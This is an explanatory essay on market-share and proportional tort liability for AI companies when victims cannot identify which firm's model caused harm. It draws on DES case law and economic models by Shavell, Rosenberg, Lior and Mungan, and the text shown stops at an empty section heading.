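# Share-based liability for AI firms: deterrence, fairness and insurance

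## What share-based liability is and which AI harms raise the question

Share-based liability is a group of legal rules that make each of several firms pay a fraction of a victim's loss, even though nobody has proved that the firm caused it. The best-known version dates from 1980, when a California court faced claims over a drug that some 200 companies had made. The question arises for AI because many companies now offer systems that can do the same harm, such as cloning a voice or writing malicious code, and the victim often sees only the result. Dividing such losses among AI companies could change what they spend on safety, which of them can afford to stay in business, and what their insurers charge. Few scholars have written directly about share-based liability for AI, so most of the evidence comes from drugs, pollution and other industries.

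### What a claimant must prove

A person who wants compensation for an injury usually sues in tort, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, lists the elements of a tort claim as duty, breach, causation and damages. If a father wires $100,000 to a stranger after hearing what seems to be his daughter's voice on the phone, he might sue the company whose model produced the voice. He must show that the company owed people like him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, for example by letting anyone clone a voice without the speaker's consent, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. His claim could fail on duty alone, since courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that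 courts should widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

Many product liability claims do not require proof of carelessness. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) explains that the claimant must still prove that the defendant's product was defective and that it caused the injury. Easing the fault requirement therefore does not help a victim who does not know whose product caused the injury.

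Lawyers call this requirement causation in fact, and the usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that the careless part of that conduct caused the loss. For example, Ramakrishnan notes that if a developer skipped a round of safety tests, the claimant must show that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard. Share-based liability keeps that burden but relaxes the requirement to prove that a particular firm's product caused the harm.

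Civil courts decide causation by asking whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, meaning with a probability above 50 per cent. If so, the defendant pays for the whole loss, and if not, it pays nothing. Suppose the father can show that the voice came from one of five companies' models, each 20 per cent likely. His case against each company is below the threshold, so he loses all five and bears the $100,000 loss himself. Every other victim with the same evidence also loses, so the five companies pay nothing for such scams, however many there are. The economist Steven Shavell's model of liability under causal uncertainty addresses this problem.

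The leading judicial answer is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that her exposure before birth had given her a malignant bladder tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and a generation later neither she nor they could tell whose product her mother had taken. The court ruled by four votes to three that her case could proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have used. Each maker would owe a part of the judgment equal to its share of sales of DES for preventing miscarriage, unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her mother took. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it very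 probably had nothing to do with the injury. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld has defended the doctrine against this charge of unfairness. Many courts refused to follow California. Page records that Missouri's highest court thought the doctrine abandoned the need to prove causation, that Illinois judges feared it would impose an almost futile administrative burden, and that the legislatures of Ohio and Georgia banned it.

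### How the rules divide one loss

Under California's rule, market-share liability, each firm owes a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales or, for an AI service, of use. Under proportional liability, the fraction is the probability that the firm caused the harm. The two rules produce the same fraction when every unit sold carries the same risk, as with tablets made to one formula, but differ when some products are more dangerous than others. Suppose the five voice companies hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the market, but the smaller companies' models have weaker safeguards, so scammers use all five equally often. Each company's risk share, the part of the total expected harm that its product creates, is then 20 per cent, whatever its market share.

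Lawmakers must also decide who bears the loss when a firm cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full amount from any one liable defendant, which can then try to recover contributions from the others. In the table, the same five companies are liable for the father's $100,000 loss, and the smallest, Firm E, is bankrupt.

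| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Firm E (bankrupt) | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Market-share, several | $40,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | owes $5,000, pays $0 | $95,000 |
| Proportional, several | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | owes $20,000, pays $0 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several | owes up to $100,000 | owes up to $100,000 | owes up to $100,000 | owes up to $100,000 | owes up to $100,000, pays $0 | $100,000 in all |

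The missing share is the part assigned to a firm that is insolvent, unknown or beyond the court's reach. In this example, it is $5,000 under market-share liability and $20,000 under proportional liability, because Firm E sold little but did as much harm as its larger rivals. Proportional liability tracks risk more closely here but leaves the victim worse off.

Joint and several liability removes that gap at the expense of the solvent firms. California had used it in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. Each hunter was liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that he had not caused it. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California declined to apply that rule unchanged because most of the 200 DES makers were not in court, as both hunters had been, and the maker responsible might well be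 among the absent. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), another DES case, the same court rejected joint liability because it conflicted with the aim of charging each maker for roughly the harm that its own drug had done. Page also describes a middle course taken in Washington. When defendants could not prove their actual shares, the courts there increased their presumed shares until the whole market was covered.

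Courts also disagree about exculpation, which means letting a defendant escape liability by proving that its own product did not cause the particular harm. California allowed it, and one DES maker left Sindell's case by showing that it had entered the market only after her birth. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used national market shares and held a DES maker liable for its share even if the claimant's mother clearly could not have taken its drug. If an AI developer had usage records showing that its system did not produce a recording, those records might end its liability under the California approach but would not under the New York approach.

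### Three kinds of causal uncertainty

The cloned voice is a case of an unknown source, because exactly one model produced the recording and the evidence does not show which. Sexual deepfakes can raise the same difficulty. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that victims should be able to sue the developers of the generating tools under ordinary product liability law, because the people who make the deepfakes are very hard to identify and typically judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe), and federal law shields the platforms that carry the images. Such a suit would give the victim a defendant who can pay, but only if she can show which developer's tool was used.

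Other harms have many contributors rather than one unidentified author. A false medical claim might be repeated across thousands of web pages written with a dozen different language models. A reader who acts on it would probably have been misled even if any one of those models had not existed, so no developer's contribution passes the but-for test. Trading agents can create the opposite problem. If agents from several firms react to one another and drive a price down, the fall might not have happened without every one of them, in which case each firm is a but-for cause of the whole loss. In both cases a firm's share would have to be based on how much it contributed, because the probability that it was involved may be close to 100 per cent.

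Several companies in a supply chain can also contribute to the same harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), responsibility for harm from general-purpose AI is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and the harm can be hard to trace to specific design choices. Hilbert imagines one company that supplies training data, another that trains the model, a third that adapts it and a fourth that deploys it. He notes that joint and several liability applies where such contributions are indivisible. He points to American liability for cleaning up polluted sites as one possible reform. As he describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. He would measure that share by how far each company's intentions shaped the harmful output, which need not correspond to its sales.

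In the remaining kind of case, a background cause might have produced the same harm without the AI system. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child with a mental illness who commits suicide after talking to a chatbot. It is clear which chatbot the child used, but not whether it caused the death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a suicide, the company's answer alleged an earlier illness of this kind. Suppose that in a large group of vulnerable teenagers eight would have harmed themselves in a given year without chatbots, and that ten do so with them. If nothing distinguishes the two additional cases from the others, the probability that a chatbot caused any one of the ten is 20 per cent. Under the ordinary rule, no family recovers. Under proportional liability, the chatbot companies would pay a fifth of each loss. Market-share liability, applied without adjustment, would charge the industry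 for all ten cases, including the eight that would have happened anyway, because market shares add up to 100 per cent.

Courts created market-share liability for claimants like those in the DES cases, who knew which drug had injured them but not which company had made it. Page reduces the conditions for the doctrine to two: several manufacturers must have made an identical product, and the claimant must be unable to identify the one responsible. Courts rejected claims over lead paint and breast implants on the first condition, because each paint manufacturer had added a different amount of lead and the implants differed in design and warnings. The only exception Page found was a 1991 Hawaii decision about HIV-infected blood products. A voice-cloning scam easily meets the second condition, but it meets the first only if a court will treat competing AI models as interchangeable.

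Proportional liability covers more cases than market-share liability, because a probability can reflect doubt about whether a background cause produced the harm as well as doubt about who did. Some AI cases will involve both. If an attacker uses an unidentified model to break into a power company's network, the court may have to ask which model helped and whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. A market-share figure is relevant only to the first question.

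### The law on AI so far, and the firms it would affect

As of December 2026, no reported American court decision or statute appears to apply share-based liability to an AI developer, although the legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed it for AI. There may be exceptions that are easy to miss. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, and one of them could contain a clause on dividing losses. A very recent ruling could also have been missed, and foreign law may differ.

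One reason for the silence is that the prominent lawsuits have not needed such a rule. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a family brought after a teenager's suicide, the claimants knew which chatbot he had used, and in 2025 the trial court allowed product liability claims to go forward. *St. Clair v. xAI*, a suit over deepfake images, also names a particular developer, and is one of the two examples in the National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Legislative proposals have concentrated on whether product liability covers AI at all. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced after a hearing in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from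 advanced technology, has drafted a model state bill that designates frontier AI models as products and, with some exceptions, their developers as manufacturers.

The bans in Ohio and Georgia protect manufacturers in product cases, so those proposals might unintentionally protect AI developers too by turning them into manufacturers. Courts in other states would have more discretion. Ramakrishnan observes that judges have often relaxed proof of causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claims, citing the DES litigation as the best-known example.

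If a court or legislature adopted a share rule, its effects would depend on the kind of company. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. They have large shares of use and the money to pay, and when customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs that may show what its system did. Small entrants have little capital and a small share of the market, though not necessarily a small share of the risk, and one large judgment could leave them judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. Releasers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The releaser usually has no record of what users do with the model, and victims have more trouble proving that it was involved. These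 groups overlap, since frontier developers and small entrants can also publish a model's weights.

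## The argument that proportional liability makes firms bear the risk they create

The economic case for share-based liability rests on firms' incentive to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less, but it loses this incentive if nobody can trace the harm to it. Economists say that a firm internalises a risk when it bears the expected cost of the harm it causes. Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1983 working paper, published 1985) identifies which rule makes firms internalise risk when courts cannot tell who caused an accident. He wrote about chemical plants, drug makers and hunters, so his conclusions apply to AI only as far as AI harms fit his assumptions.

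Shavell's measure is expected liability, the damages a firm might owe multiplied by the chance of owing them. A 5 per cent chance of owing $1,000 is an expected liability of $50. In his model, firms make socially desirable choices when their expected liability equals the expected harm they add. They then go ahead with an activity only if it is worth more than the expected harm, and take a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

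### One firm and a background cause

Shavell starts with a firm whose activity creates a 30 per cent chance of an accident that would cause 1,000 in harm. A natural cause creates a separate 10 per cent chance of the same accident. The firm therefore adds 300 in expected harm, and it should go ahead only if the activity is worth more than 300 to it. The 100 in expected harm from the natural cause is irrelevant to that decision because it would arise anyway.

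Courts can trace some of these accidents but not others. Shavell works through two versions of the case, which differ only in how many accidents of each kind are untraceable.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Untraceable part of the firm's accidents | two-thirds | one-fifth |
| Untraceable part of natural accidents | one-half | three-quarters |
| Chance of an accident traced to the firm | 10% | 24% |
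| Chance of an untraceable accident | 25% | 13.5% |
| Probability that the firm caused an untraceable accident | 80% | 44.4% |
| Expected liability, more-likely-than-not test | 350 | 240 |
| Expected liability, proportional | 300 | 300 |

In the first version, the chance of an untraceable accident is 25 per cent, of which 20 points come from the firm and 5 from nature. Because the firm is the probable cause of every such accident, it pays for all of them in full, as well as for those that courts trace to it. Its expected liability is 35 per cent of 1,000, or 350, which includes 50 for accidents that nature caused. A firm that valued the activity at 320 would give it up, although that benefit exceeds the 300 in harm it would be expected to cause.

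In the second version, the firm contributes 6 of the 13.5 points. Its probability of causation is below one-half, so it pays for none of the untraceable accidents and expects to owe only 240. A firm that valued the activity at 270 would go ahead with it, even though the expected harm would exceed the benefit.

Under proportional liability, the firm in the first version pays 800 for each untraceable accident. Its expected payments are 200 for untraceable accidents and 100 for traced ones, a total of 300. In the second version it pays 444 for each untraceable accident, and its expected payments are 60 for untraceable accidents and 240 for traced ones, which also total 300.

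The match does not depend on the numbers. Let p be the chance that the firm causes an accident, n the chance that nature does, and L the loss. Let a and b be the fractions of the firm's and nature's accidents that courts cannot trace. The firm's expected liability is then

p(1 − a)L + (pa + nb) × [pa ÷ (pa + nb)] × L = pL

The first term covers traced accidents. In the second, the chance of an untraceable accident cancels with the denominator, leaving paL. The two terms add up to pL, which equals the expected harm the firm adds, however many accidents are untraceable.

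Moving the threshold away from 50 per cent would not solve the problem. With a 90 per cent threshold, the firm in the first version would escape liability for every untraceable accident and expect to pay only 100. Shavell shows that a court could do better by also considering other information, such as how much firms of this kind usually gain from the activity. Making them pay would drive out useful activity if most gain between 300 and 350, while excusing them would encourage harmful activity if most gain between 100 and 300. But the court could still charge only 350 or 100, when the right figure is 300.

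### Incentives to take care

A threshold can also lead a firm to take too much or too little care. Suppose the firm in the first version could cut its accident risk from 30 to 6 per cent. Its probability of causation in untraceable cases would fall from 80 to 44.4 per cent, below the threshold, so it would not be liable for them. Its expected liability would fall by 330, from 350 to 20, so it might spend 300 on a precaution that prevents only 240 of harm.

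Too little care is the more likely problem when a firm is a minor source of the risk. In another of Shavell's examples, nature creates a 30 per cent risk and the firm creates a 10 per cent risk, which it could reduce to 8 per cent. Half of the firm's accidents are untraceable, and it avoids liability for those because its probability of causation is below 50 per cent whether or not it takes care. The precaution would prevent 20 of harm but save the firm only 10, so the firm would not spend 15 on it. Under proportional liability, the firm's saving equals the harm prevented in both examples.

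These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, is less sensitive to untraceable accidents because a firm can avoid liability by taking due care. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 10 and reduces a firm's expected harm from 300 to 280. Even if the firm expected to escape liability for 95 per cent of its accidents, its expected liability for carelessness would be 15, so it would take the precaution. Negligence fails to induce care only when the chance of escape is very high compared with the cost of care. In another example, a precaution costing 18 would prevent 20 of harm, but half of the firm's accidents are untraceable, so its expected liability for carelessness is only 15. Proportional liability raises that to 30, so the firm takes the precaution.

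The benefit of proportional liability for AI depends partly on whether developers face strict liability. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, argue that they should, because under negligence a careful developer owes nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, and so has no incentive to limit its activity level (how much of the risky activity it does). They would confine strict liability to risks that developers could predict given the state of the art. If victims cannot identify the developer responsible, however, it still pays nothing under strict liability with the ordinary standard of proof, a gap that proportional liability would close.

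### Small risks on the coattails of large ones

Shavell's next case replaces nature with a second firm. Firm A creates a 30 per cent risk of a loss of 1,000, and firm B creates a 10 per cent risk of the same loss. As in the first version above, two-thirds of A's accidents and half of B's are untraceable if both firms operate. A is the probable cause of every untraceable accident, so the more-likely-than-not test makes A liable for all of them. A therefore expects to pay 350 and B expects to pay 50, although B causes expected harm of 100.

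If the activity is worth 400 to A and 75 to B, B should stay out because its activity does more harm than good. But B goes ahead because it gains 75 and pays only 50. In Shavell's phrase, B rides "on the coattails of A". If the activity is worth 325 to A and 125 to B, both should operate, but A withdraws rather than pay 350. Proportional liability charges A 300 and B 100, so each firm makes the right decision in both situations.

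Every firm can also escape liability. Shavell imagines two firms that each create a 10 per cent risk and would each gain 75 from operating. Neither should operate, because each would do 100 of expected harm. If both operate, half of each firm's accidents become untraceable, and each firm is exactly 50 per cent likely to have caused any one of them, which is not enough for liability. Each firm then expects to pay 50 and make a profit of 25. Firms could exploit this by coordinating their entry into the market. Shavell expects the problem of firms entering when they should not to worsen as the number of possible causes grows, because each is then more likely to fall below the threshold.

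### Three AI firms

The following invented example applies the same reasoning to AI. Three firms sell models that criminals use to break into company networks. Each break-in costs the victim $100 million, and nobody can tell which model the attackers used. On average, firm A's model causes five break-ins a year, firm B's three and firm C's two. The firms are strictly liable, and the break-ins would not have happened without their models.

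The probability that Firm A caused any one incident is 50 per cent, just short of the ordinary standard, and the other two firms' probabilities are lower still. So no firm pays any of the $1 billion annual loss. Under proportional liability, each victim collects $50 million from A, $30 million from B and $20 million from C.

| Firm | Incidents a year | Annual bill, ordinary proof | Annual bill, proportional | Proportional bill after A halves its incidents |
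|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $0 | $500 million | $250 million |
| B | 3 | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| C | 2 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |

Suppose that A could halve its incidents by screening its customers better. The yearly total would fall from 10 to an average of 7.5, and the probability that A caused any given incident would fall from 50 to 33.3 per cent. A's annual bill would fall by $250 million, which equals the harm avoided, so A would be willing to spend up to that amount on screening. B and C would each pay a larger fraction of fewer incidents, and their bills would not change. Under ordinary proof, A would save nothing, so liability would give it no financial reason to screen anyone.

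If A caused six incidents a year instead of five, while the others still caused three and two, the probability that A caused any given incident would rise to 54.5 per cent and it would owe the full $1.1 billion. Preventing the sixth incident would then save A $1.1 billion but spare victims only $100 million in losses.

Ben-Shahar's survey of the economic literature, *Causation and Foreseeability* (2000), reports that other scholars call a firm's repeated escapes under the 50 per cent test "recurring misses". It also sets out the main economic argument against proportional liability. The legal scholar David Kaye judged the rules by the size of courts' mistakes, adding the money defendants wrongly pay to the money they wrongly keep. The ordinary rule does better by that measure. In the example above, it produces an error of $100 million per incident, because the responsible firm pays nothing.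 Proportional liability produces an average error of $124 million, because the responsible firm still pays too little and the other two pay for harm they did not cause.

Shavell replies that mistakes matter mainly through their consequences, such as how much of a carcinogen firms release and whether its victims receive compensation, both of which Kaye's measure leaves out. Shavell's measure is the relevant one for a legislator trying to reduce break-ins, because the rule with the smaller errors lets three firms cause $1 billion of harm a year without paying for any of it. Someone who thinks a court's first duty is to avoid charging the wrong defendant has reason to prefer Kaye's.

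### Conditions for the result

Shavell warns against treating the results of such a simplified model as direct policy recommendations. In the AI example, A's saving equals the harm avoided only if every victim sues. If victims sue over half the incidents, A's bill starts at $250 million, and halving its incidents saves it only $125 million. The same happens if courts award half the true loss, a real possibility where they are reluctant to compensate purely financial harm. The firms must also be able to pay, since a $200 million bill gives little extra incentive to a company with $10 million.

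Perhaps the most demanding condition is that courts can estimate each firm's probability of causation and revise it as the firm becomes more careful. If A halved its incidents but the court kept its share at 50 per cent, as it would under a fixed market share, A would keep only part of the benefit of its safety work. In Shavell's formal model, the court knows how often each party causes accidents and how often those accidents are untraceable. Hilbert expects such knowledge to be scarce for AI. He argues that linking a harmful output to a particular design choice takes the expertise and resources to audit a black box, and ideally access to the developer's proprietary systems. A court estimating shares in the break-in example would need to know how often attackers used each firm's model, but would not need to explain each output.

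The case for proportional liability also depends on who has the information. Pelled, in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, argues that economists should favour proportional liability when the parties and the court are equally uncertain, and an all-or-nothing rule when the parties can observe the facts but cannot prove them to the court. When only one side has the information, either rule can be better. If an open-weight model runs on a stranger's computer, everyone may be equally uncertain. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may know far more than the victim, so Shavell's result is less secure in that case.

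Shavell's model also leaves out the cost of going to court. He expected proportional liability to bring more lawsuits, because claimants would have a reason to sue even when the probability that the defendant caused their harm was below 50 per cent. He thought more of those suits would go to trial, since the parties would have to argue over the exact probability, and each trial would involve more defendants and cost more. He therefore recommended no general change to the law, but he found proportional liability appealing where uncertainty about causes was common, as with many environmental and health risks. He observed that a drug maker might well expect nobody to trace a cancer to its product, but could hardly expect to go unidentified if one of its trucks ran over a pedestrian. AI developers face both kinds of risk, since victims can usually identify a chatbot but not the model behind a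 cloned voice.

### Rosenberg's case for suing together

In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), the legal scholar David Rosenberg addressed the conditions that victims must sue and that courts must estimate probabilities. He wrote about products such as DES and asbestos, which exposed large numbers of people to a risk of disease. Many victims could not prove causation under the ordinary standard, and separate trials cost so much that lawyers did not want the cases. Rosenberg proposed a proportionality rule, under which a manufacturer would be liable for the proportion of all injuries attributable to its product. Victims would sue together in class actions. Courts would cut costs further by awarding damages from a schedule of standard amounts or by ordering defendants to finance an insurance fund for the people exposed.

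The procedural part of the proposal is essential because proportional liability by itself makes each claim smaller. *Class Actions for Mass Torts* (Rosenberg, 1987) points out that lawyers who work for a percentage of the award discount a case by the probability of causation. The father defrauded by a cloned voice could claim at most $20,000 from any one of the five companies, and his lawyer would receive only a fraction of that. Each company can spread the cost of experts over every similar claim, while each claimant must pay for the same research again. Many victims would therefore never sue, and the companies would still not bear the cost of the harm they caused. To prevent this, Rosenberg wanted courts to be able to start class actions on their own initiative and to stop victims from leaving to sue alone.

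Critics replied that such actions sacrifice individual justice, because a court that averages thousands of cases ignores what is particular to each. Rosenberg answered that separate trials give most victims little real control over their cases, and that before the accident everyone exposed faces much the same risk and shares an interest in preventing it. He also rejected the idea that evidence about a particular person is fundamentally different from statistical evidence, since eyewitness testimony, for example, also only makes one account more probable than another.

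The federal judge Jack Weinstein quoted that argument with approval in litigation by Vietnam veterans who blamed the herbicide Agent Orange for cancers and other illnesses. Weinstein (1984), in *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, imagined ten manufacturers and ten million people exposed to their product. Doctors expect 1,000 cases of a certain cancer in that population but find 1,100. The chance that the product caused any one case is about 9 per cent, so every victim who sued alone would lose. In a class action, the court could instead value the 100 additional cancers at $1 million each and order the manufacturers to pay $100 million, or about $90,000 for each of the 1,100 patients. A company that made 20 per cent of the product but caused 60 per cent of the harm, because its version was more toxic, would pay 60 per cent of the total.

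Weinstein also showed that the ordinary rule is unstable when the evidence is statistical. If exposure more than doubles the number of cases, the probability that it caused any given patient's illness exceeds 50 per cent, and every patient can recover in full. Otherwise, none can. A reasonable estimate might put the increase between 80 and 120 per cent, so the defendants would owe either nothing or full damages to every patient, depending on which figure in that range the court accepted. Under Weinstein's approach, a small change in the estimate changes the amount owed only slightly.

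His opinion approved a settlement, so it is not evidence that the method deters firms. Rosenberg acknowledged in 1987 that courts had combined compulsory class actions with averaged damages only in settlements, never by imposing them on unwilling parties. He still emphasized deterrence in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996), which considered claims by people who had been exposed to a wrongful risk but not yet harmed. He concluded that deterrence was the strongest reason, and perhaps the only one, for handling these claims collectively.

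For AI, Rosenberg's approach looks most promising where many people suffer similar losses. Thousands of families defrauded by cloned voices could sue together, and a court could apply a schedule of damages based on the sums they lost. The court would still need to estimate how much fraud would have occurred without AI and how often criminals used each company's tool. Epidemiologists could compare people exposed to a chemical with people who were not, but an equivalent comparison is harder for voice fraud because anyone with a telephone may receive a fraudulent call. A standard schedule would not suit a few large, dissimilar losses, such as attacks on a hospital and a power company.

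### Lior's proposal for AI

Lior (2024) makes the most direct proposal for AI in *Holding AI Accountable*, a short article arguing that existing tort law can cope with the technology. She recommends market-share liability when it is unclear which company's AI caused the harm, because a few very large technology companies dominate the industry, their machine-learning systems resemble one another, and some injuries will appear only years later, as they did with DES. She mentions AI-assisted gene editing and some harms from facial recognition. She also expects the rule to encourage companies to document and track their products, though this would depend on whether good records could reduce what they owe.

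Lior adds a moral argument from earlier proposals on self-driving cars and online harms. Companies in one industry learn from each other's experience and work to the same safety standards, so all of them are partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market. Under Shavell's reasoning, by contrast, each firm should pay only for the risk it adds. Shared knowledge may show that a company ought to have fixed a known flaw, but not how much of the resulting harm that company caused, and a careful firm could end up paying for harm caused by rivals that ignored the same lesson.

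Because the industry is concentrated, a victim might need to sue only a few companies to meet California's substantial-share requirement. But Lior offers no data on those companies' shares and no method for calculating them. A court could measure share by users, revenue or volume of output, and a company would owe a different amount under each. The court would also have to define the market, since a company could have a large share of overall chatbot use but almost no share of voice-cloning use.

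She also needs evidence that the models are similar. Two language models can share a basic design while one refuses to write malicious code and the other complies. Courts could treat such differences in safeguards as they treated the differences between lead paints, and reject a plaintiff's claim. The comparison with DES is weaker for some delayed harms than for others. A clinic that edited a patient's genes would probably have a record of the software it used, so the patient would not need a share rule to identify the supplier. A person misidentified years ago by an unknown facial recognition system might need one. Because developers replace their models frequently, the court would then have to reconstruct the market, and the error rate of each system in it, for the year of the mistake.

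## The objection that market share is a poor measure of risk

A company's market share does not fall when it makes its product safer. Under the rule that Lior proposes for AI, a developer that prevented a break-in would therefore share the savings with its competitors, including those that had done nothing. Economic critics argue that this weakens the incentive to take care, and that market-share liability can also charge safe firms too much for each extra sale.

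### Who gains when one firm takes more care

The three firms in the earlier example cause five, three and two break-ins a year, each costing $100 million. If their market shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, each firm at first pays the same under market-share liability as under proportional liability. The bills differ once firm A halves its break-ins. The yearly loss falls from $1 billion to $750 million, but under market-share liability A still pays half of it.

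| Firm | Market share | Bill before | Bill after A halves its incidents | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500 million | $375 million | $125 million |
| B | 30% | $300 million | $225 million | $75 million |
| C | 20% | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million |

A has prevented $250 million of harm but saves only $125 million, and its rivals save the rest. If the customer screening that prevents the harm costs $150 million a year, A will not pay for it. Under proportional liability it would, because it would save the full $250 million.

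The general rule follows from a short calculation, which is original rather than taken from the literature. Let firm i sell qᵢ units out of an industry total of Q, so that its market share is sᵢ = qᵢ/Q. Each of its units causes expected harm hᵢ, and the industry average is h. Total harm is then Qh, and the firm pays

sᵢ × Qh = qᵢh

If the firm prevents $1 of harm by making its own units safer, total harm falls by $1, but the firm's payment falls only by its market share, sᵢ. A firm with half the market saves 50 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, and a firm with a tenth of the market saves 10 cents. Ben-Shahar reports that the economist Marino also concluded in 1991 that a firm bears the full cost of its care but receives only a share of the benefit. The gap narrows as the firm's market share grows, and it disappears if the firm has a monopoly.

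Firms also have less incentive to research safeguards because rivals can copy what they discover. Ben-Shahar notes that Richard Delgado and Susan Rose-Ackerman both raised this problem. They speculated that it might be better to hold the firm with the best opportunity to do safety research fully liable than to divide liability among all firms.

Much of the mismatch between market share and risk was hard to see in the DES cases. In *Accounting for Risk Disparity*, Grimm contrasts DES, which was inherently dangerous, with Factor VIII, a blood-clotting treatment whose danger depended on how carefully each firm produced it. A DES maker could do little to make a given dose safer, so the main way to reduce the harm was to sell less. AI models are more like Factor VIII, since a developer can add safeguards without withdrawing the model.

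### The charge for an extra sale

The same formula gives the cost of selling one more unit when rivals' sales stay the same. The firm pays h for the extra unit. The sale also moves the industry average slightly towards hᵢ, which changes what the firm owes on everything else it sells. Together, the two effects make the charge

(1 − sᵢ)h + sᵢhᵢ

The correct charge is hᵢ, the harm the extra unit does. When all products are equally dangerous, as with identical doses of DES, hᵢ equals h and the charge is right. Otherwise the charge differs from hᵢ by (1 − sᵢ)(h − hᵢ), so a firm that is safer than average pays too much for each additional sale and a more dangerous firm pays too little.

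Suppose the three AI firms sell 100 large contracts between them, and each contract initially creates $10 million of expected harm. After A improves its screening, its contracts create $5 million each, and the average across all 100 falls to $7.5 million. One more contract would cost A $6.25 million in liability, although it adds only $5 million of expected harm. C would pay $8 million in liability for one more contract, although it adds $10 million. Relative to the harm each firm adds, liability would then favour growth by C over growth by A, the safer firm.

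### Mungan's comparison with strict liability

In *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability*, Mungan (2024) asks whether ordinary strict liability would do better than market-share liability. Under the strict liability rule he considers, a firm pays only if a court can establish that its product caused the harm. In his model, firms make products that may harm third parties, and each firm chooses precautions that make its products less likely to do so. The firms engage in Cournot competition, meaning that each chooses its output given its rivals' output, and total output determines the price.

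Mungan finds that firms produce less under market-share liability than under strict liability, because market-share liability ties what they owe more closely to what they sell. Strict liability gives them at least as much reason to take care, as long as the probability of holding the injuring firm liable is no smaller than its market share. In that case, strict liability leads to greater welfare unless it causes firms to produce too much.

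In a hypothetical example, four firms each have a quarter of the market and sell 100 units a year. Each unit creates $1 million of expected harm, and courts can trace 40 per cent of the harm to the firm responsible.

| Rule | Firm's saving if it prevents $10 million of harm | Charge for one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Market-share | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Strict, 40% of harm traced | $4 million | $400,000 |
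| Strict, one of the four firms chosen at random | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Proportional, with accurate shares | $10 million | $1 million |

Charging a firm less than the harm it causes can be an advantage when the firm faces little competition, because such firms already restrict their output to keep prices high. Polinsky and Rogerson, in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, studied a related case in which buyers underestimate a product's dangers. They found that strict liability leads firms with market power to take the right precautions but produce too little. If undercharging these firms for harm leads them to produce more, it partly offsets that shortfall.

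The third row illustrates Mungan's conclusion that, even if courts cannot identify the injurer, they would do better to pick one firm at random and make it pay all the damages than to use market shares, provided that overproduction is not a concern. Every firm would need the same chance of being picked, because if the chances matched market shares, each firm's expected bill would be the same as under market-share liability.

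Where overproduction is a concern, Mungan suggests combining the random choice with damages greater than the victim's loss. Quadrupling damages in the example would give each firm the correct saving of $10 million and the correct charge of $1 million. But each firm would then expect to pay $400 million a year, the total harm done by all four, and some might leave the market. Mungan also discusses litigation costs, research incentives and the possibility that firms behave differently.

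Dividing every loss equally among the firms would cost them the same on average as an equal draw. In a model of two competitors, Charreire and Langlais (2017) find that market shares lead to lower output and less care than equal division. In another version of the model from the same year, they find lower output but more care, with an ambiguous effect on total harm. The effect on output therefore looks more secure than the effect on care, which seems to depend on how the model represents precautions.

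None of these models was built for AI, and Mungan's condition about tracing limits what his can show. The condition fails when nobody can tell which AI model the attackers used. If a developer has half the market, courts would have to trace at least half of its incidents for strict liability to be sure to induce as much care as liability based on market shares. Overproduction may also be a concern for AI tools that are free or very cheap to use. Mungan compares strict liability only with fixed market shares. Shavell's rule, in the last row of the table, provides a much stronger incentive to take care if courts can estimate the shares accurately, although its full charge for each unit could still depress output in a market with little competition.

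### Priest's doubt about the whole approach

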